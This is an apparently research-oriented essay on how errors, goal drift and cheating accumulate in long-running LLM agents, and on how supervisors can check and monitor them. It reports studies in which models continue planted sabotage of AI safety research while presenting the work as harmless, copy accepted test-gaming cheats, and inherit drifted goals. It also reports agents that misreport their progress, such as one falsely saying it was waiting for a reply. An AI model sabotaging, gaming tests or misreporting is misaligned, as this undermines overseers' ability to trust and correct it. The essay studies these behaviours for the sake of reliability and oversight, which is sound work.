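*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested how accuracy changes when a conversation contains the same wrong answer several times and the user never objects. After five such turns, accuracy on coding problems fell by an average of 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three small open models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10–42% after one wrong answer and by 24–62% after five.

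Much of this is copying. After ten repetitions of a wrong option, 75% to 99% of the open models' wrong choices on a four-option science test were that option. Copying an old total would rarely give the right answer in the running-sum task, so it's probable that the science test measures a tendency to repeat a particular mistake and the running-sum task measures a tendency to make more mistakes of any kind.

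These studies cover newer models, but none repeats the running-sum experiment or includes the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost little accuracy, which suggests that the effect may shrink as models improve, but the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are a reason not to assume so.

### A simple feedback model

A short formula shows how much self-conditioning could matter. Divide a run into blocks of, say, 20 turns, and suppose that

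$$e_{k+1} = \varepsilon + \beta\,e_k,$$

where $e_k$ is the share of errors in block $k$, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate after a clean record, and $\beta$ is the strength of self-conditioning. If $\beta$ is below 1, the error rate settles at

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\beta}.$$

This is the same kind of recursion as for rollout errors, with $\beta$ as the amplification factor. The table uses an assumed $\varepsilon$ of 2%.

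| $\beta$ | Error rate in the tenth block | Rate at which it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | keeps rising until every turn is wrong |

With $\beta = 0.5$, self-conditioning doubles the error rate and then has no further effect. The error rate grows out of control only when $\beta$ is close to 1.

The formula is only an illustration. None of these experiments estimates $\beta$, and the true relation may not be linear. If a few errors have little effect and many have a large one, the same agent could have two stable error rates, and a run of errors could move it from the lower rate to the higher one.

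In the model, cleaning up an agent's context is more worthwhile when $\beta$ is high. Software that removes a random half of the errors from the context halves $\beta$. If $\beta$ starts at 0.9, the settled error rate falls from 20% to 3.6%, but if it starts at 0.5, the rate falls only from 4% to 2.7%.

### Editing or trimming the context

In the ALFWorld experiment, deleting one failed action from the record raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. These gains come from different sets of runs, since only some runs had two failures to delete, so they can't be compared directly. Deletion also shortens the context, so the gains aren't due to the missing errors alone.

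Cheng and colleagues tried a more selective method. The model wrote a general strategy without relying on the draft, then used the strategy to decide which steps of the draft to keep. On hard graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.0% without a draft, 16.9% with a wrong draft and 43.7% with the filtered draft. The method was less effective for Qwen3-32B on questions about code, where the scores were 75.8%, 54.9% and 62.9%. The method also at least doubles the computation and relies on the model's judgment of which steps are sound.

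The same researchers also tried training, fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. With a wrong draft in the context, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 AIME problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on the 2025 problems. The fine-tuned model also made less use of correct drafts.

Nam and colleagues put deliberate mistakes into the context during reinforcement learning. This made small models much better at ignoring planted errors, but not consistently better at correcting their own errors over several attempts. Ignoring a wrong answer only restores the ability the model had before it saw that answer, which sometimes isn't enough to solve the problem.

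Removing errors from what an agent reads can also remove useful information. An error message may show that a tool needs a password, and an agent that no longer sees the message may try the tool again without one. Developers can keep the full log for human reviewers even if they trim what the model reads.

A developer can also train the agent to make fewer errors. *The Cost of Failure* describes a training method that rewards an agent for the share of its tool calls that execute properly, as well as for completing the task. Qwen3-8B completed 41.2% of ALFWorld tasks after this training and 31.2% after training on task success alone. Failed actions and error messages made up 2.8% of its record instead of 8.7%. Having fewer errors in its record may have helped the agent, but making fewer invalid moves would improve its results anyway.

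### Inherited goals

A record also shows what an agent has been trying to do, and a model may continue that as well. *Goal drift* is an agent's departure from the goal in its instructions. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulated investment fund. Each agent had instructions to pursue one goal, such as profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed it toward another, such as lower emissions. All the agents drifted to some extent, though strongly worded instructions reduced the drift considerably.

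Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the others showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal.

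Part of this drift may be a failure to undo earlier decisions rather than a change of goal. In a variant with a planned switch from an emissions goal to a profit goal, several models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. The researchers counted this as drift because the instructions required the models to put the whole budget toward the current goal.

In another test, each model continued its own record. It pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The thinking version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched to lowering emissions.

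The results depend heavily on the setting. When Menon and colleagues moved the experiment to a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients, most models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's drift. They think the simpler task may be the main reason, but the runs also differed in length and in the values at stake.

### Continuing misconduct

An agent might also continue deliberate misconduct that it finds in its record. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026) tested four Claude models as research assistants inside a fictional AI company. None sabotaged the research when they started from a clean record. The institute then used another model to write the beginning of a sabotage attempt, including the reasoning behind it, and had each Claude model continue from there.

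Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued after a record that included reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning did not match its output in 65% of cases. For example, it reasoned about sabotage but presented the work as harmless. The figure was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Testing a model from a clean start therefore gives only partial evidence about how it will behave when it takes over someone else's work. However, all the models could tell these scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they otherwise would.

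Another weakness of tests with edited histories is that a model may notice it didn't write the history it is shown. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 was shown records in which it appeared to have misbehaved, it answered in 88% of cases that the messages were not its own.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents that work in teams read one another's records as well as their own. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so honest code always failed it. The instructions prohibited special code to get around the test but allowed the agent to stop and report the problem. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

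Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But the instructions can account for much of the rise. When Vaid told the agents in one added sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents with an empty record cheated (44%). In an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, the cheating rate was 44% with none and 96% with one.

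In one comparison, 72 of 84 agents cheated when the record presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, and all 84 did when it presented the same code as a teammate's. The agent's own record thus had a strong influence, but not a stronger one than a teammate's.

Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, but also that it shows agents a method that works. The first explanation fits the effect of the labels, and the second would explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats.

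The behavior also carried over to new problems. In one experiment, agents solved a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty team record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation with notes removed most of the carry-over, much as a shorter context helped in the running-sum task.

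Models differed widely in how often they cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating also varied by programming problem. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds on one problem, while none of the 3,055 agents cheated on another.

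## Feedback, recovery and reliability over long tasks

An agent's record contains the agent's own errors and also replies from the real environment, any of which may show that something has gone wrong.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, while searching for a flight, typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake on the next step, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's website to resume the search. A world model might have predicted that the departure field was filled in correctly, and nothing later in the rollout would have contradicted that prediction.

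### How far observations limit errors

In a rollout, the error after one more step is at most $L e_t + \varepsilon$, where $L$ is the amplification factor and $\varepsilon$ the model's own mistake. Suppose an acting agent makes the same prediction, then receives an accurate observation and moves its estimate a fraction $K$ of the way toward it. The limit becomes

$$e_{t+1} \le (1-K)(L e_t + \varepsilon),$$

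so the amplification factor falls from $L$ to $(1-K)L$. With $L = 1.1$, errors stop growing without limit once $K$ exceeds 9%. At $K = 10\%$ the error levels off at $90\varepsilon$ or less, and at $K = 50\%$ at about $1.1\varepsilon$. An agent can therefore make rather poor use of its observations and still avoid runaway growth. For a language-model agent this is only an analogy, since nobody has measured its $K$.

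Feedback can't correct an error if no observation bears on it. An agent that puts a wrong figure in a market report may finish the report without seeing any sign of the mistake. Feedback can also be ambiguous, as when a failed test shows that a program is broken but not which of the last twenty edits broke it. Even when feedback is clear, an agent can misread it. If it searches the wrong folder, finds nothing and concludes that the file doesn't exist, its estimate is less accurate than if it had observed nothing.

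Late feedback can add many steps to a task even when it is accurate. Suppose 1% of steps contain an error, and the agent tests its work only at the end of each block of steps, repeating the whole block if the test finds an error. Finishing 1,000 steps of work then takes about 1,100 steps with 10-step blocks, 2,700 with 100-step blocks, and more than 150,000 with 500-step blocks.

Even prompt and accurate feedback can't reverse some actions, such as deleting the wrong directory.

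### Step accuracy and task length

LeCun's formula also applies to an agent's steps. If each step is independently right with probability $p$ and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$, which falls to 50% at

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p},$$

which is 69 steps for an accuracy of 0.99 and 693 for 0.999. Now suppose the agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do any harm. Only the remaining errors count, so $1-(1-p)(1-r)$ replaces $p$ in the formula. The table shows the number of steps at which success falls to 50%.

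| Step accuracy | No errors repaired | Half repaired | 90% repaired | 99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 138 | 693 | 6,931 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,386 | 6,931 | 69,314 |

Repairing nine out of ten errors increases the length of task an agent can complete as much as making only a tenth as many errors would. This calculation leaves out the steps that repairs take and assumes that every unrepaired error makes the task fail.

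Irreversible errors limit how much recovery can help. If 5% of errors can't be undone, an agent that repairs all the others can extend its 50% length at most 20-fold, from 69 steps to 1,386 at a per-step accuracy of 0.99. To extend it further, the agent has to make fewer irreversible errors.

### How often agents recover

Duan and colleagues collected 1,259 recorded runs of agents working on websites and in desktop software. Two language models marked the errors in each run, and three researchers checked every annotation. An error counted as recovered if the agent resolved it without outside help before the record ended.

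The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%. The rate was 55% in a set of computer-use tasks and 33% in a set of web tasks, which a different agent performed. Recovery usually took two or three steps, although one took 78. In 172 of the 725 cases, the agent showed no sign of recognizing the error. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages without learning anything new, then choose the right product.

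On tasks where all three computer-use agents made errors, the agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors and the one built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4%. Under the $p^t$ formula, this improvement would make the feasible task nearly 60% longer even if the newer model made as many errors as the older one. Both are now well behind the best models.

Duan and colleagues also examined whether one recovery helps with the next. They paired each error that an agent had recovered from with every later error in the same run, which produced 613 pairs. The agent recovered from the later error in 56.8% of all pairs. The rate was 76.0% for the 200 pairs in which both errors were of the same type and 47.5% for the other 413.

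Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. But the figures would look similar if some types of error were easier to fix than others. Suppose an agent learns nothing from experience and recovers from 90% of typing errors and 10% of planning errors, which are equally common. Its overall recovery rate is 50%. An error it has recovered from is nine times as likely to be a typing error as a planning error, so it recovers from 82% of later errors of the same type. Separating learning from ease of repair would require comparing recovery rates for the same type of error with and without an earlier recovery.

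Recovering from only some errors didn't seem to help agents finish their tasks. Agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Runs with partial recovery contain at least two errors, so they may have involved harder tasks. Agents completed some runs despite unrepaired errors, so such errors aren't always fatal, contrary to the simple formula.

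When an agent makes an error, a classifier can partly predict whether the agent will recover. Duan and colleagues trained one on the task and up to five recent steps, and it was right in 74% to 77% of test cases. But it missed between a quarter and two fifths of the errors that the agents never resolved.

### A half-life for agents

The most widely used data on long tasks come from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents software tasks and times skilled people on most of the same tasks. It fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the human completion time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several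 times faster than people on tasks they complete.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the $p^t$ formula to these data, with one minute of human working time as the step. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant *hazard rate*, the term in survival analysis for the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If so, the 50% time horizon is a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

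Ord found that this curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one parameter instead of two. He took this fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

A constant hazard rate also implies that an agent's 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or about 0.32, times its 50% time horizon. The measured ratios are lower. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the time horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 80% time horizons were roughly a fifth of the 50% ones. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), the forum user tdo reports time horizons of 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a ratio of 0.18.

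In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, relies on another researcher's reanalysis, which fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k},$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the time scale. If $k$ is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and if $k$ is below 1, it declines. The estimates of $k$ were significantly below 1 for every agent and clustered around 0.6. For people, $k$ was about 0.37. Newer agents had a larger $\lambda$ but much the same $k$.

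The table shows what these values imply for an agent or person with a 50% time horizon of two hours.

| | $k=1$ | $k=0.6$ (agents) | $k=0.37$ (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length for 99% success | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |
| Task length for 80% success | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower $k$ means better results on tasks beyond the 50% time horizon and worse results on short tasks. The figure of under a tenth of a second is absurd, which suggests that any such curve may mislead when used far from the data. The type of curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% time horizons 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% time horizons are deeply uncertain, although much useful work needs 99% reliability. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon because measuring it would take many more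 very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate seem to decline even when it is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its success rate over all tasks is 80% at 20 minutes, 50% at about 91 minutes and 25% at eight hours. The 80% time horizon is then 0.22 of the 50% one, close to the measured ratios. A constant hazard rate with a half-life of 91 minutes would give a success rate of 2.6% at eight hours.

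This happens because attempts at the hard tasks fail early. The pooled hazard rate starts at 1.2% per minute, but after three hours nearly all the surviving attempts are at easy tasks, and the rate has fallen to 0.2%. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. The curve for people has the same problem, because it also pools people of different ability.

The hazard estimates are based only on whether an agent completed each task, not on when it went wrong. They come from comparing short tasks with long ones, so a decline "as a task goes on" is inferred and has not been observed within a run.

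Repeated runs suggest that an agent's success depends heavily on differences between tasks. METR runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would end the same way on only about 3% of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% time horizon, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run ended the same way, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and success depended only on the system and the task's length.

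Some tasks probably contain an obstacle that a given agent can't get past, since random slips at each step wouldn't produce so much agreement. Ord's account of many subtasks could still be right, because a longer task has more places for such an obstacle. But trying again would seldom help.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI systems and compared this with the time humans took. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A constant hazard rate can't produce this flat range. For example, an agent with a half-life of 15 minutes would complete 91% of two-minute tasks but only 25% of 30-minute ones. The flat range also means that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

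### Time horizons in late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold per year. If 80% time horizons (the length of tasks that models complete with 80% reliability) are still a fifth as long as 50% ones, then at this rate models reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about eight months after they reach 50%.

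Progress is weaker on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the article, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

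Lack of feedback could hold models back both in training and during the task. In coding, the kind of test that provided rewards in training can also reveal mistakes while the agent works. An agent designing an evaluation has no such test at either stage, so these results can't show at which stage the lack of feedback matters more.

The gap also appears in ordinary work. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead of with an automatic check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80% time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as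 long as Google's. But the comparison uses METR-style figures estimated from other benchmarks, so part of the difference may come from that conversion.

### How firm the numbers are

The trend in time horizons is more stable than any single model's estimate. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and revised some existing tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell by only 21%, from 165 days to 131.

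METR's task suite is weakest on long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those; the other times were estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but an estimate near a working week still depends on how accurate METR's human times for them are.

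Errors in the measured human completion times affect the time horizons more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may also have used more skilled people on the harder tasks. This bias has not been tested and could change the doubling time too.

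Small samples also make the measure easy to influence. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could raise a model's score by training it on cybersecurity contests, because the original suite had very few tasks lasting two to four hours and many of them were such contests.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Their revisions change the estimates most for systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are now far behind the best systems. They warn that among much longer tasks, difficulty may again start to rise more slowly or more steeply with task length. Doubling a time horizon from one week to two might then be much easier, or much harder, than doubling it from one hour to two.

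### Small steps and voting

A developer can also try to prevent errors from accumulating by splitting a task into tiny steps and having several copies of a model vote on each one. In a scheme called *first-to-ahead-by-k*, the model answers the same step repeatedly until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. If the votes are independent, each is right with probability $p$, and all wrong votes agree with one another, the correct answer wins with probability

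$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and a required lead of three, about one step in a million goes wrong, so a task of a million steps succeeds about a third of the time. Requiring a lead of four raises this to 99% and takes about four votes per step. Without voting, the task would almost never succeed. Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate by a factor of about 99, so the number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

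Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model for its time, made all of them without an error.

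For each move, the model received the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and replied with the next move and the resulting position. The software discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because these tended to contain errors. It passed only the answer that won the vote to the next step, so the model never read its earlier failed attempts. The run was open loop in the sense used here, because each position came from the model's own output, and voting corrected the kind of errors that an acting agent can correct from observations.

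The demonstration relied on favourable conditions. The researchers knew in advance how to divide the task, and the prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle, so the model only had to carry out a plan. As in the running-sum task, each step required only the latest result, here the current position and the last move. Software projects rarely work like that, and a bad design decision may be impossible to recognize from any single step. METR restricts its tasks to work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so its long tasks are probably harder to divide in this way.

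Voting also works only if software can compare the answers. It can easily check whether two copies of a model chose the same disk, but two correct drafts of a function or a report may share almost no lines.

The most demanding condition is that the right answer must be the most common one at every step. Suppose the model is nearly perfect except on one step in 100,000, where it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is very high, but a million-step task contains about ten such steps. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the wrong answer wins at each of these steps 77% of the time, so the task almost always fails. Requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer even more likely to win. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest that such consistent failures are common in harder work, at least for whole tasks. Where all six runs failed, a vote among them could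 not have chosen a correct answer.

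## Overseeing long autonomous runs

A vote among copies of a model can't catch a mistake that every copy makes, so a supervisor outside the vote has to catch it. The supervisor, whether a person or another program, must decide how often to check a run, what to check, and when to step in. Few experiments compare these choices directly, so most advice about them is inferred from how errors arise and spread.

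### How often to check

Suppose a check costs as much as $c$ minutes of work, errors arrive at random once every $M$ minutes on average, and each check finds any error made since the last one. The agent then throws away the work that it built on the error. An error can fall anywhere between two checks, so if the checks are $T$ minutes apart, it wastes $T/2$ minutes on average. The loss per minute of work is

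$$\frac{c}{T}+\frac{T}{2M},$$

which is smallest when

$$T=\sqrt{2cM}.$$

Computer engineers use the same formula to decide how often a long calculation should save its state. The table applies it to invented numbers.

| Situation | Best interval | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|
| $c=1$, $M=200$ | 20 minutes | 10% |
| Errors three times as frequent | 12 minutes | 17% |
| Each check finds only half of the errors | 12 minutes | 17% |
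| An error spoils the whole interval, including earlier work | 14 minutes | 14% |
| A check costs 10 minutes | 63 minutes | 32% |

The exact interval matters little. In the first case, checking every 10 minutes or every 40 would raise the loss only from 10% to 12.5%. Because of the square root, the best interval halves only when errors become four times as frequent. If an agent's error rate triples during a run because its record fills up with mistakes, the supervisor should shorten the interval from 20 minutes to about 12.

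If a check misses half of the errors, an error survives for one and a half intervals on average instead of half an interval, so it does three times the damage. This is why the second and third rows agree. But this assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching the error. If a check can't detect a certain kind of error, running it more often adds work without catching those errors.

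The formula also assumes that the agent can redo the work. When an action could do irreversible harm, the supervisor has to review it beforehand. Suppose a payment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and a wrong payment would do as much damage as losing 10,000 minutes of work. The expected loss is ten minutes, so a one-minute review is worthwhile if it would stop more than a tenth of the wrong payments. A sensible schedule would therefore combine periodic checks of ordinary work with a review before each dangerous action.

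### Where errors enter

Errors may not occur at a constant rate. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (November 2026) studied 95 failed runs by systems in which several language-model agents work together. They had Claude read each trajectory in full and record the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run.

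If an agent made half of its serious errors in the first 18% of a run, errors would be about 4.6 times as frequent there as later. The square-root rule would then put the early checks about twice as close together as the later ones. But choosing the earliest fault in each run lowers the 18% figure. People had already marked the decisive mistake in each of the 88 runs, and Claude chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Most of these runs also had only a few dozen steps or fewer, so the figure may not hold for runs that last hours.

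In 68 of the 95 runs, the trajectory contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven of these runs. In 41, they had the evidence in their input and never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

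The table shows which controls Claude judged would have reached the error, and which would have been the most direct.

| Control | Would have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 runs | 11 runs |
| Fixed statement of the task and its limits | 64 | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
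| Requiring a source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |

These judgments are based on records of the runs, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The study also has no successful runs for comparison, and a judge that reacts to every piece of contrary evidence might interrupt many runs that would have turned out well.

In 35 runs, restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it. Errors in those runs lose more time than the check-interval formula assumes, unless the supervisor also corrects the plan.

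### The work or the agent's account of it

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who read only those reports would have thought Turner was slow to answer, but the chat showed that the message had gone to the wrong person.

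Reviewing the work helps only if the reviewer looks for faults. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) told some language models to judge whether a code change was correct and others to find bugs in it. One change, which failed, added a field to a list so that a search would return it. An ordinary reviewer found this plausible and gave it an 85% chance of being right. A bug-finding reviewer gave the change a 25% chance because it noticed that a later function would still drop the field.

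Across 100 coding tasks, the bug-finding instructions reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, they lowered the estimates for good and bad changes by almost the same amount, so the model became more cautious but no better at telling them apart.

A reviewer also needs the right context. A fresh reviewer hasn't spent hours building on a mistaken assumption, but may not know what the user asked for or what the agent has permission to do. A reviewer that reads the whole record gets that information, but also reads all the agent's arguments for carrying on. Since language models can follow a wrong draft even after rejecting it, this reviewer may repeat the agent's mistake.

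One compromise is to show the first reviewer only the task, the actions and their results, and the second the full record, including the agent's reasoning. The supervisor then investigates any disagreement between them. This proposal is an inference, but tests of a monitor on Anthropic's 2026 security incidents, described below, give it some support.

Agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may share blind spots. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 4%. But if 10% of errors are invisible to both because they believe the same false statement, together they miss about 11%. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot cannot bring the figure below 10%.

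Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before any work began, whether coding tasks would succeed. All three gave the same answer in 87% of cases, but that answer was right in only 13% of those. The models all tended to expect success. When told to look for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

### Predicting the outcome separately

A supervisor can also compare the agent's assessment of its progress with a separate forecast of the result. An agent that judges each step and adds up the remaining ones is making something like an iterated forecast. A model fitted to past tasks and their final outcomes would give a direct forecast, without using the agent's intermediate conclusions. If the agent predicts success but similar tasks have usually failed, the run deserves a closer look.

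The comparison with econometrics is only an analogy here, and the evidence for it is mixed. In the coding experiment, forecasts made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished code for all three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In one case, the early forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. The later reviewer saw a plausible-looking change and gave 82%, but the change failed.

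Early forecasts can still be inaccurate. Gemini 3 Pro predicted early on that it would succeed with an average probability of 99%, but it succeeded 22% of the time. These models had no special training on the outcomes of similar tasks.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent to state, at each step, its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Training compared this confidence with the final outcome, using the same kind of squared penalty as *Internalizing the Future*. On a household text game, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

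The agent, based on a small and now old model, mostly learned to predict which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Such forecasts can therefore help a supervisor decide which tasks to delegate or watch closely, but are less useful for deciding which run to stop.

A trained confidence score is also worth comparing with simple predictors before anyone trusts it, because some of what looks like self-knowledge may reflect how long the run has lasted. On recorded runs in two of three environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output did better than the trained confidence score, probably because failing runs tend to last longer.

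### Can the agent's confidence be trusted?

Agents without special training are usually far too confident, much as an iterated economic forecast can come with narrow intervals that miss the truth. In the coding experiment, the models reviewed finished work by an agent built on the same model:

| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
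| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A supervisor could use past results to correct an average like this, for example by reading "73%" as 35%. Ranking the runs is harder. Researchers often measure ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

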